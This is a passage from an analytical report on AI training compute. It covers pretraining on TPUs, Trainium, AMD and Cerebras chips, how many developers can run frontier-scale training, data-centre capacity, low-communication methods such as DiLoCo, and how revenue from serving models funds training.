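| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 | 84.7 | 71.6 | 81.4 | 84.6 |

The fairest comparison is with GLM-4.5-Air, because Z.ai made it from the same base. Prime Intellect's version did better on all four tests, although its lead on AIME was only about two of the 30 problems. It beat DeepSeek's much larger model on AIME but trailed it on the other three tests, with the widest gap in science. The results don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of imitating R1. Scores were still rising when the run ended, and Prime Intellect planned to continue with more tasks for agents.

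At a hypothetical rent of $3 per GPU-hour, INTELLECT-3's two months of training would cost about $2.2 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford but a hospital probably can't. A smaller project, reinforcement learning for the two CantoneseLLM models, took 1,697 GPU-hours. Failed attempts brought the total to 2,472, which would cost about $7,400 at the same rent. Reinforcement learning used five times as much GPU time as all the group's other training of those models, so cheaper rollouts would have reduced the largest part of the bill.

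INTELLECT-3 used Nvidia GPUs for both generating rollouts and training, so rival chips played no part in it. A small group that moved its rollouts to Trainium might save up to a third of the cost, but it would have to handle the mismatch between the two makes of chip itself.

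## Large models pretrained on chips other than Nvidia's

Google pretrains its Gemini models on TPUs, and Gemini has been one of the leading model families since 2023. Rival chips can therefore be used for frontier pretraining, at least when one company designs the chips and develops the model. Anthropic trains on Trainium but doesn't disclose which stages of training it runs there, so the evidence for Trainium is weaker. The best-documented runs on AMD's and Cerebras's chips are far below the frontier.

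### Google's TPUs

Google's first TPU, in use from 2015, could only run models, but the second version, released in 2017, could also train them. In 2022, Google used 6,144 TPU v4 chips for what was then the largest known training run. *PaLM* (Chowdhery et al., 2022) describes the resulting dense model, which has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens of text. That works out to about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

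When Google trained PaLM on its TPUs, the model's own calculations used 46 per cent of the chips' peak arithmetic capacity, a measure called model FLOP utilisation. Meta reported 38–43 per cent for Llama 3.1, which it trained two years later on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100s. The models and clusters differed too much for this comparison to show that TPUs are more efficient, but Google clearly did not lose much efficiency by avoiding Nvidia.

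Google has published less about Gemini. Its 2023 report on the first Gemini models describes training across several data centres but gives no parameter, token or chip counts. Epoch AI estimated that training the largest of them took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPU v5p chips each, again in more than one data centre. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs.

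Designing the chip, network and software together helped Google with the hardest parts of a large training run. A TPU v4 system connects 4,096 chips, each linked directly to six neighbours. Optical switches connect blocks of 64 chips, so Google can rearrange the blocks to suit how it has divided a model, or leave out a block with a broken machine. Google also writes the compiler, which can use the network's layout to schedule calculations and data transfers together.

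Google's engineers could improve the whole system by running their own models on it, whereas a start-up with a new chip must first find a developer willing to use it. During the first Gemini runs, Google's engineers kept copies of the model's state in the memory of other machines, so they could recover from a failure without a slow reload from storage. The share of time that the largest job spent on useful computation rose from 85 to 97 per cent. By Gemini 2.5, a run could drop the failed part of a system and continue within tens of seconds at about 97 per cent of its normal speed.

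Companies other than Google can also pretrain on TPUs. Apple reported in 2024 that it had trained its server model on 6.3 trillion tokens with 8,192 TPU v4 chips, at about 52 per cent utilisation. Apple did not need to design the chips, but it had far more money and engineers than most would-be developers.

### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is the group of data centres that Amazon filled with Trainium2 chips for Anthropic. SemiAnalysis writes that Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023, with an option to raise this to $4 billion, and that Anthropic committed to using Amazon's chips the following March. In November 2024, Amazon invested another $4 billion and Anthropic named AWS its primary training partner.

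Semafor reported in March 2025 that Anthropic had agreed to train its next Claude model on Project Rainier, after using TPUs and Nvidia GPUs for earlier ones. By December, AWS had installed more than 500,000 chips to help train Anthropic's newest models, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Amazon Stock Rises On New Chip Debut Aimed At Nvidia And Google*.

Half a million Trainium2 chips are enough hardware for frontier pretraining. Each chip has a peak speed of 667 teraFLOPS on 16-bit numbers, according to SemiAnalysis. At 40 per cent of that speed, 500,000 chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 3, one of the largest runs of 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The chips could do that much computation in about five weeks, if they could all work on one run.

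It is unknown whether Anthropic has used Trainium chips for pretraining. Its statements that it trains Claude on Trainium could refer to rollouts or fine-tuning. Ríos and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI discloses which hardware it used for which model, or how it divided the work between suppliers. The practice of pausing some training jobs during the day would also suit pretraining poorly, because a run that continued only at night would take two or three times as long.

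Anthropic has probably done some pretraining on Trainium, because it chose AWS as its main training partner when pretraining Claude was still a large part of its computing needs. But no specific Claude model is known to have been pretrained on Trainium, whereas Gemini is known to have been pretrained on TPUs.

### Amazon's own models and Odyssey-3

*HLAT* (Fan, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) fully documents smaller runs in which Amazon's researchers pretrained models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens, using 4,096 first-generation Trainium chips. Training the larger model took about 7.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a quarter of what DeepSeek used for V3 later that year.

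Amazon used Trainium along with Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips for its commercial Nova models, according to its 2024 technical report, which does not specify which chips were used for which models or stages. Ríos and colleagues report that Epoch AI's database lists Nova Pro under both Trainium and Nvidia. The Decoder's *Amazon's Nova 2 undercuts OpenAI and Google on price* describes tests in which its successor, Nova 2 Pro, was near the top group but behind other companies' leading models.

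Amazon pretrained Ergo on GPUs, although ITPro reported in the subheading of *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* that it was trained on Trainium3SR, the decode system. The error may have arisen because Matt Wood of AWS said Amazon "co-developed" Ergo with its Trainium chips, when he was talking about making the model fast and cheap to run.

Amazon's choice of GPUs counts against Trainium, though a tight schedule or a shortage of Trainium chips may explain it. Ergo may not have been a frontier run either, since even with the 20 trillion tokens assumed earlier, it would have used less than 2 per cent of the FLOP estimated for Grok 3.

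According to MarketBeat, Oliver Cameron, chief executive of the start-up Odyssey, told Amazon's conference that the company had trained Odyssey-3 on Trainium3, the newest chip, and achieved 3.5 times the performance per dollar. Odyssey-3 is a world model, which predicts how a physical scene will change and can help to train robots. Cameron did not give the model's size or the number of chips, and the reported claim has no named baseline. If Odyssey compared Trainium3 with GPUs several years old, much of the gain would come from newer hardware. The example still shows that a small company can train a commercial model on Trainium.

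### Software that specialists could work around

Trainium was harder to use for training than for inference because research code keeps changing, but this affected some developers much more than others. Chen and Patel say Amazon's new PyTorch support is intended for everyone who isn't a specialist at a frontier laboratory. The specialists could manage without it because they write kernels for the chip directly.

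A Trainium3 chip has eight cores, which its software can present separately or in groups. SemiAnalysis wrote in December 2025 that expert programmers at Amazon and Anthropic want to control one or two cores at a time, while most researchers want all eight to behave as a single device. Amazon did not plan to support the single-device option until mid-2026.

Working around poor software is a fixed cost, so it favours large developers. Suppose that adapting a training system to Trainium takes 50 engineers a year at $200,000 each, or $10 million, and that Trainium then cuts computing costs by 14 per cent, as SemiAnalysis estimated before the newer benchmarks. The developer would break even only after spending about $71 million on computing. A company with a $5 million computing budget would save $700,000 but lose more than $9 million overall. If better software let one engineer do the work in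 a year, the break-even point would fall to about $1.4 million.

Amazon presented TorchNeuron, its new PyTorch software for Trainium, on 19 October 2026 and released it for free. ITPro's *Amazon targets Trainium gains with new TorchNeuron developer tool* describes a test in which Amazon's engineers ran the same training program on a conventional chip and on Trainium. The model learned the same things at the same rate on both. This is useful evidence that the software computes gradients correctly, which is hard to check in other ways. But "the same rate" probably refers to progress per training step, not per hour or per dollar. Clubic's *Avec TorchNeuron, Amazon ouvre une brèche dans la forteresse logicielle de NVIDIA* notes that Amazon published no performance comparisons with competing chips at the launch.

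Chen and Patel found one Trainium tool, the profiler, better than Nvidia's or AMD's. It shows what each part of the chip is doing and so where a program loses time. Amazon has also hired the engineer who led Google's effort to run PyTorch directly on TPUs. Google is continuing that work under the name TorchTPU. Both companies are therefore trying to make their chips usable by people who have programmed only Nvidia's.

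Amazon is also still designing for training with its next chip. MarketBeat reports that Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, should have ten times the arithmetic performance of Trainium3 but only five times the memory bandwidth. Raising arithmetic performance more than bandwidth helps training and prefill more than decode, although part of the tenfold figure may come from using lower-precision numbers.

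### AMD and Cerebras

Developers have completed pretraining runs on AMD GPUs since at least 2024. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, trained its 7-billion-parameter OLMo model twice, once on up to 1,024 AMD MI250X GPUs and once on 216 Nvidia A100s. *OLMo* (Groeneveld et al., 2024) reports that the two versions performed almost identically after 2 trillion tokens. The researchers changed little except the hardware, which makes this a cleaner comparison of the chips than most.

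Larger models are possible on AMD hardware, at least in trials. In *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, Dash and colleagues (2023) reached about 32 per cent of peak speed with a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 MI250X GPUs in the American government's Frontier supercomputer. They measured speed and did not train the model to completion, so the result provides little evidence about how training would hold up over months of failures and repairs.

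Zyphra, a San Francisco start-up, completed a full pretraining run on newer AMD chips in 2025. Its ZAYA1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, of which 760 million are active for each token. Zyphra trained it on roughly 12 trillion tokens with 1,024 MI300X GPUs and AMD network equipment. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, ZAYA1's training state takes 133 GB. That fits in the 192 GB of one MI300X, so Zyphra did not have to split the model between GPUs, as it would have with 80 GB H100s.

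AMD says Zyphra's cluster delivers more than 750 petaFLOPS of training performance, or 56 per cent of peak. This is probably the speed the cluster can sustain on large matrix multiplications, not the speed it reached while training ZAYA1. At 750 petaFLOPS, pretraining would have taken only about 20 hours.

Cerebras has trained language models on its wafers since 2023. The largest model in its first family, Cerebras-GPT, had 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 257 billion tokens using 16 wafers. Because the weights stay in a separate memory unit, engineers divide only the text between wafers, not the model. This removes some of the most difficult programming that a GPU cluster requires, but it did not lead to frontier runs. Cerebras's partners in Abu Dhabi later used its systems to train Jais 2, an Arabic and English model with 70 billion parameters. Even with 3 trillion tokens,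 that run would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half as much as DeepSeek's V3.

The last column below uses Epoch AI's estimates for the largest known training run when each model appeared: GPT-4 in 2023, Gemini Ultra in early 2024 and Grok 3 in 2025.

| Model | Chips | Active parameters (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | FLOP | Largest known run of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (2022) | 6,144 TPU v4 | 540 | 0.78 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | PaLM itself |
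| Cerebras-GPT (2023) | 16 wafers | 13 | 0.26 | 2.0 × 10²² | 1,000 times larger |
| HLAT (2024) | 4,096 Trainium | 70 | 1.8 | 7.6 × 10²³ | 70 times larger |
| OLMo on AMD (2024) | up to 1,024 MI250X | 7 | 2 | 8.4 × 10²² | 600 times larger |
| ZAYA1 (2025) | 1,024 MI300X | 0.76 | 12 | 5.5 × 10²² | 7,000 times larger |

Developers may also have done larger runs without publishing them. For example, Ríos and colleagues use public reports to link Meta to both Google's and AMD's training chips, but they do not identify a run.

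### What downloaded models reveal about training hardware

Ríos and colleagues made what they believe is the first systematic survey of the subject. In early May 2026, they took the 4,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and searched each one's description, code and research paper for signs of the hardware used to train it. Of 3,876 models in the results, 1,581 (41 per cent) showed signs of Nvidia chips. At least 40 per cent gave no usable sign.

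If each model counts once, all other chipmakers together account for at most about 745 models, and Nvidia accounts for at least 68 per cent of the models with any sign of whose chips were used. Chinese developers are adopting domestic chips. Zhipu AI (Z.ai) has documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips, and DeepSeek's V4 uses a mix of Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to news reports.

The method probably overstates Nvidia's share somewhat. The survey treats a mention of CUDA as strong evidence of Nvidia hardware and can stop searching once it finds one. But PyTorch also uses the name "cuda" for AMD's GPUs, so that old programs run unchanged, and a developer may mention CUDA only in instructions for running the finished model. The survey also did not track Cerebras chips, although Cerebras-GPT was trained on them. It errs in the other direction by counting Apple's MLX software as a sign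 of Apple hardware, since many people use MLX only to run models on a Mac.

More accurate labels would still not show how much pretraining was done on each chip. A small model that sorts documents counts as much as Kimi K3, and an organisation that fine-tunes a downloaded model on one Nvidia GPU can add another Nvidia entry. Gemini, Claude and GPT-6 Astra are absent because nobody can download them. Epoch AI's database of notable models includes closed models, but lists training hardware for only 38 per cent of them.

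The survey is good evidence that Nvidia remains the usual choice among people who publish models. It supports only weak conclusions about the frontier, where a single training run on TPUs can use more computing than it took to train thousands of popular downloadable models combined.

### More suppliers for the same developers

A developer can now choose a supplier other than Nvidia even for the largest pretraining runs, at least if Google will provide the chips. Switching reduces concentration among suppliers without adding a developer. If five equal developers all use Nvidia's GPUs, and one then moves to TPUs and another to Trainium, the supplier index falls from 10,000 to 4,400, but the developer index stays at 2,000.

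The actual examples are similar, because Google and Anthropic were already leading developers.

A newcomer that wants to avoid Nvidia may have to rent chips from a competitor, since Google and Amazon both develop their own models. AMD is a more independent supplier because it has no comparable model business, but among the companies whose chips have plenty of HBM, it has the least evidence of large pretraining runs.

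Rival chips help developers below the frontier. Zyphra and Odyssey trained their own models on them, and better PyTorch support should make this practical for more companies. But if Zyphra's 1,024 GPUs ran at 40 per cent of peak, they would need about 24 years to match the compute used to train Grok 3. Matching it in three months would take around 97,000 of these GPUs.

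## What keeps frontier pretraining in few hands

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than any other run with a public estimate. It also estimates that the run used 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost $490 million. These figures rest largely on xAI's public statements, which were often vague, and they appear to include reinforcement learning. If xAI used as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, as it said, pretraining alone took about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than the estimate for the previous model, Grok 3, so at least one of these numbers is probably far from correct.

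Epoch AI lists 33 models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, from twelve developers that include Mistral in France, Huawei in China and the oil company Saudi Aramco. Only five of the twelve have a model with at least a tenth of Grok 4's training compute: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The list gives no figures for Google's newest models, so Google qualifies through its first Gemini model, which is exactly at the cut-off. Meta qualifies through a model that was still in training.

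That list seems to end in mid-2025, and there are no public estimates for the leading closed models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't tell whether the count is still five. The largest runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI has projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but one developer can release several of them, and a fixed threshold gets easier to reach every year.

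### The largest data centres

More is known about the data centers than about the training runs inside them. The power figures below come from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November. The capacities come from a separate Epoch AI series, whose values for these dates are projections. xAI is now called SpaceXAI.

| Site | Owner | Main users | Power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
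|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 820,000 (June 2026) |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic | 946 | 1.1 million (July 2026) |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1.0 million (November 2026) |

New Carlisle draws the most power, but Colossus 2 has the most computing capacity, probably because Amazon's Trainium chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt than Nvidia's newest GPUs. The ranking is uncertain because Epoch AI expects about 80 per cent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and first and third place differ by less than that factor.

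The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. China is far behind on this measure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

None of these sites is necessarily devoted to a single training run. An owner can divide a site among many jobs and customers. SpaceXAI, for example, rents part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, a competitor.

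### Ten thousand chips or 145,000

The number of chips a run needs depends on its size, its length and how much useful work each chip does:

chips = training FLOP / (useful FLOP per second per chip × seconds)

Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's peak 16-bit rate. DeepSeek's V3 run works out at roughly 3 × 10¹⁴ and Grok 4's, from Epoch AI's figures, at 5.6 × 10¹⁴, so this is a reasonable middle value. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes 10,000 chips about a month. In the table, every run lasts 100 days and each chip costs $2 an hour, close to what Epoch AI assumes for an H100.

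| Run | FLOP | Chips for 100 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 870 | $4 million |
| Entry to Epoch AI's list | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $14 million |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | $690 million |
| Growth trend, December 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 1.45 million | $6.9 billion |

The first two rows describe competent pretraining, which can produce a useful model and is within reach of many organisations. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) lists 13,800 GPUs in Mistral's French cluster, 23,536 in the German public supercomputer JUPITER and 10,000 in a Deutsche Telekom data centre in Munich. Any of these clusters could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month or less if its owner used it only for that run.

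The last two rows are frontier pretraining runs, which far fewer sites can handle. Only xAI's Colossus 1 has more than 145,000 chips among the clusters of H100s and closely related Nvidia chips that Air Street Press tracks. Newer chips have since made a run of Grok 4's size easier. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, enough on paper to complete such a run in 111 days. But by then Grok 4 was half a year old, and the companies ahead of Alibaba had several times as much capacity at one site. No site in the first table could finish the hypothetical run in the last row in 100 days.

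Renting compute for one large training run is also only part of what a frontier developer spends. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's research and training compute in 2025, up from about $5 billion in 2024. The 2025 amount would pay for 18 runs like Grok 4's. A newcomer that raised only enough for one large run would have no money left for the experiments needed to decide which model to train.

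The developer with the most chips doesn't necessarily do the largest training run. In December 2025, xAI had the least capacity of the five frontier developers that Epoch AI tracks, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.2 million for Anthropic and 1.7 million for OpenAI. If all of OpenAI's chips could have worked on one run, they could have supplied Grok 4's H100-hours in six days. Companies may well have done larger runs than Grok 4's that outsiders can't estimate.

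### Why inference fleets don't add up to a training cluster

If 145,000 H100s are enough to match Grok 4, twenty hosting companies with 7,250 each have the combined computing power to do it. Getting all those chips to work on one model is the hard part.

For a model the size of Amazon's Ergo, the 145,000 chips would compute a training step on 16 million tokens in about 0.09 seconds at the assumed speed. Each company would then have to exchange gradients with the others before starting the next step. At 16 bits each, the gradients total 2.2 TB, which takes nearly three minutes to send over a 100-gigabit connection between cities, so the chips would be idle more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Inside a data centre, every chip has its own fast link, so the chips can split the transfer. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that chips in an ordinary pretraining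 run update each other several times per second.

Faster chips would also have to wait for slower ones, which matters if one company owns H100s and another owns Trainium chips. Chips such as the Groq LPU couldn't take part because they have too little memory.

Chip failures become very frequent at this scale. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates clusters in which each chip is interrupted once a year on average, rather than once every five years, as assumed earlier. In a cluster of 150,000 chips, that means a failure about every three and a half minutes. A conventional training run that stops for every failure would waste 28 per cent of its chip time.

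The capacity is also already committed to paying customers. Willison (2026) quotes a stock market filing describing SpaceX's contracts to rent out parts of Colossus and Colossus 2. Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. SpaceX could therefore get its chips back fairly quickly, but it would lose monthly rent equal to the cost of two and a half Grok 4 training runs. An ordinary host that lent its servers to a 100-day training run would also have to turn away paying customers.

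There is little idle capacity to lend. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. Even Anthropic had to secure $5 billion of computing through short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, at much higher prices than under its multiyear contracts, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). Hosts' spare chips at night are better suited to rollouts than to pretraining.

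### Training with less communication

The network problem comes partly from exchanging gradients after every step. DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, makes these exchanges far less frequent.

Each group of chips, called a learner, begins with the same weights and receives different text. It trains alone for H steps, often hundreds, with an ordinary optimizer such as Adam. The M learners then compare their weights with the ones they started from and average the differences:

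Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here θ_m is the weights that learner m has reached. A second optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared weights, from which every learner starts again. This optimizer keeps some momentum from earlier rounds, and the DiLoCo paper reports that it gives much better models than simply averaging the weights.

If the twenty companies split the same batch and exchanged weights every 500 steps, they would compute for about 45 seconds between exchanges. The transfer would still take nearly three minutes at 16 bits, but only 44 seconds if they sent the differences at 4 bits. The 100-gigabit connection would then be just barely fast enough for them to send one set of results while computing the next.

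The original DiLoCo sends everything at once, which briefly requires a fast connection. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times. In both versions, the learners wait for each other, so one broken machine can delay the rest.

Decoupled DiLoCo removes the waiting. A central program collects a fragment from whichever learners are ready, as soon as a minimum number have reported, and waits slightly longer only if there is time to spare. It gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that fails misses some updates and rejoins later. The simulation gives these percentages of chip time spent on useful work:

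| Set-up | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run that stops at each failure | 72 | 38 | 18 |
| One run that continues without the failed part | 88 | 69 | 40 |
| 16 independent learners | 99 | 96 | 86 |

Google's researchers trained real models on roughly a thousand chips while simulating the failures expected in a cluster of 2.4 million, and the models performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. This is good evidence that the method tolerates failures, but weaker evidence that models trained with far more computation would also match conventionally trained ones.

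### Pretraining over the internet

Kryś and colleagues distinguish two uses of these methods. In distributed training, one company coordinates its own data centres in several places. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute chips, usually to train a model that no large company controls. Decentralised training is the more serious challenge to proposition 4, because it could let people without a large cluster pretrain a large model.

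INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect completed in late 2024, is the best-known early example of distributed training. Contributors on three continents supplied up to 112 H100s and trained a model with 10 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes and spent about 83 per cent of their time computing when the contributors were spread around the world. But the run used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a hundredth of what qualifies for Epoch AI's list. Kryś and colleagues note that models from such projects scored below others of similar size, though the developers mainly wanted to show that the method worked.

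Covenant-72B, a dense model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, is among the largest documented decentralised runs of 2026. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. Its developers say it performs competitively with conventionally trained models that had similar or larger budgets. By the usual formula, the run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 but about 1,000 times less than Grok 4. The increase over INTELLECT-1 took roughly 16 months, a growth rate of a little under fivefold a year. The frontier is growing at about the same rate, so on these two examples decentralised projects aren't catching up. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, though, and a single well-funded project could change it.

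Even a training run open to anyone requires a good server, because every learner in DiLoCo needs a complete copy of the model and its training state. At 16 bytes per parameter, that is 1.15 TB for Covenant-72B, which fits on eight large GPUs. For a model as big as Ergo, it is 17.6 TB, which would take nearly a full rack of Nvidia's newest GPUs. Contributors could in principle divide one copy between them, but they would then have to exchange data in every layer. Kryś and colleagues call it an open question whether savings like DiLoCo's are possible for that kind of communication.

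Even a very large number of volunteers might not be enough. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak and was the first such pool to pass 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Volunteers couldn't apply all of that to training a language model, but even if they could, they would need about 16 years to match Grok 4. Money is also short. By mid-2025, the most prominent start-ups in the field had raised around $145 million in total, less than a third of the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. Prime Intellect went back to a single cluster to train INTELLECT-3.

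Kryś and colleagues replied that large companies can adopt any of these methods, and that reply has held up well. Google researchers developed DiLoCo and its successors. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data centre, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. These companies can also connect their sites with private optical fibre, whose capacity a group of volunteers can't match. Low-communication training changes where the chips can be, but it doesn't reduce the number needed for a run of a given size.

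Decentralized training could let the largest developers train even larger models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes dividing a 10-gigawatt run into ten 1-gigawatt blocks, because 10 gigawatts is hard to obtain in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* outlines such a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but expects developers to build sites of several gigawatts first. Decentralized training does help newcomers with competent pretraining, since two universities with a modest cluster each could train one model together.

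### How serving changes the budget for training

Competition in inference chips can free GPUs for frontier pretraining, increase the revenue that pays for it, or help cheap hosts take that revenue away. The evidence is strongest for the increase in revenue.

Moving inference to other chips could plausibly free enough GPUs for a frontier training run. About half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference, which would be roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents of its year-end capacity. Moving a sixth of that work to Cerebras's wafers would free 145,000, enough to repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days. But OpenAI doesn't publish how it reassigns its GPUs, and it may use the freed ones to answer more questions. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry isn't buying enough computing to meet demand, even with nearly $700 billion in capital spending expected in 2026.

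OpenAI's contracts show how large the effect could become. Air Street Press counts 26 gigawatts in them, 10 for Nvidia systems and 16 for chips from AMD and Broadcom. Most of this capacity hasn't been built yet, and the contracts don't reserve the Nvidia chips for training.

Capacity also moves between developers, as in SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic. xAI built Colossus to train Grok. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which rents some of the site to Anthropic, a competitor with more customers. It's unclear from the filing Willison quotes whether Anthropic uses the chips for training or inference. Either way, growing demand for Claude has left SpaceX with fewer of its own chips for pretraining.

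In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of about $4.5 billion and spent $2.7 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. The remaining $1.8 billion covered less than half of the $4.1 billion it spent on computing for training, and investors had to provide the rest.

Anthropic's revenue reached $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, about 20 times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Its operating loss was only $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Customers therefore pay for nearly all of Anthropic's operations, including whatever training it does. This is the cycle of cumulative advantage described at the start. Rival chips contribute to it because Anthropic serves many of those customers on Trainium.

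The accounts show that Anthropic can afford a frontier run far more easily than in 2025, and that a newcomer without customers would have to raise the whole amount from investors. They don't show that Anthropic is putting its money into larger pretraining runs, and it could be spending it on reinforcement learning, experiments or more inference instead.

Revenue growth has also allowed Anthropic to commit to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all on compute and infrastructure, over a period extending to 2045. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) warns that the company could struggle to pay if demand is nearing saturation. In that case, a developer might cut its training budget, or train more with computing it had already paid for.

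There is no good evidence that cheap hosting of open-weight models has reduced the leading developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, although open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. The number of customers that had spent at least $100,000 in the past year rose from about 950 to 11,900. Existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as before, which is hard to reconcile with many of them leaving for cheaper models.

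Growth slowed from 146 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. Competition from open-weight models could be one reason, but so could a shortage of computing power, or customers already having all the AI they want. Without cheap alternatives, a developer might have charged more, but we can't tell from the accounts how much higher revenue would have been.

Companies that distil Claude also pay Anthropic to use it, at least when they use real accounts. Asianet Newsable lists the revenue from this as unresolved, but it is probably small. On the assumptions used earlier, the answers in Alibaba's alleged campaign, the largest, would have cost about $3.8 million. Even a full bill a hundred times as high would be about 3 per cent of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue.

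### GPT-5 and the value of a larger run

Proposition 4 would matter less if large pretraining runs stopped producing the best models, and GPT-5 was a sign that this might be happening. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, earlier GPT releases had each been about a hundred times larger than the one before, so GPT-5 should have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP of pretraining. But Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 performed better and came out six months later.

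The exact sizes are uncertain. One Epoch AI estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $63 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. Elsewhere, Epoch AI expected GPT-4.5 to cost only slightly less than Grok 4. The conclusion depends only on which model used more compute, and OpenAI hasn't published either figure.

Epoch AI attributes the reversal to the falling cost of improving models through post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Until 2024, most language models used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training models to reason then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training needs only $20 million for pretraining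 and the same $2 million for post-training.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, training tasks and time. Anthropic's models were ahead of OpenAI's in programming, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon. On this account, OpenAI made GPT-5 smaller because it was in a hurry, so GPT-5's size is little evidence of how good a larger model would have been.

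Epoch AI also argued that the saving would be temporary. It cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 per cent of pretraining compute to the same amount in eight months. Another tenfold increase would then make the total budget much larger, so developers would have as much reason as before to make pretraining more effective. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but there is no public estimate of its training compute, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

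The tenfold saving helps smaller developers. If 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP is right for GPT-4.5, a developer competent at pretraining could reach comparable performance with a tenth of that, or about 1,850 chips running for 100 days. But the largest developers get the same saving on a much larger budget. OpenAI's total research computing probably grew between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

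Longer reasoning makes inference a larger share of a model's total computing cost. If a billion people each asked a model with Ergo's proportions one question a day, and each answer took 10,000 tokens, most of them reasoning, inference would use as much arithmetic in six days as the 20-trillion-token pretraining run assumed earlier. A small operator benefits somewhat because it can pay for long reasoning only on the questions that need it. But a developer with a billion users has a strong reason to spend more on pretraining too, if a better base model reaches the same answers in fewer tokens.

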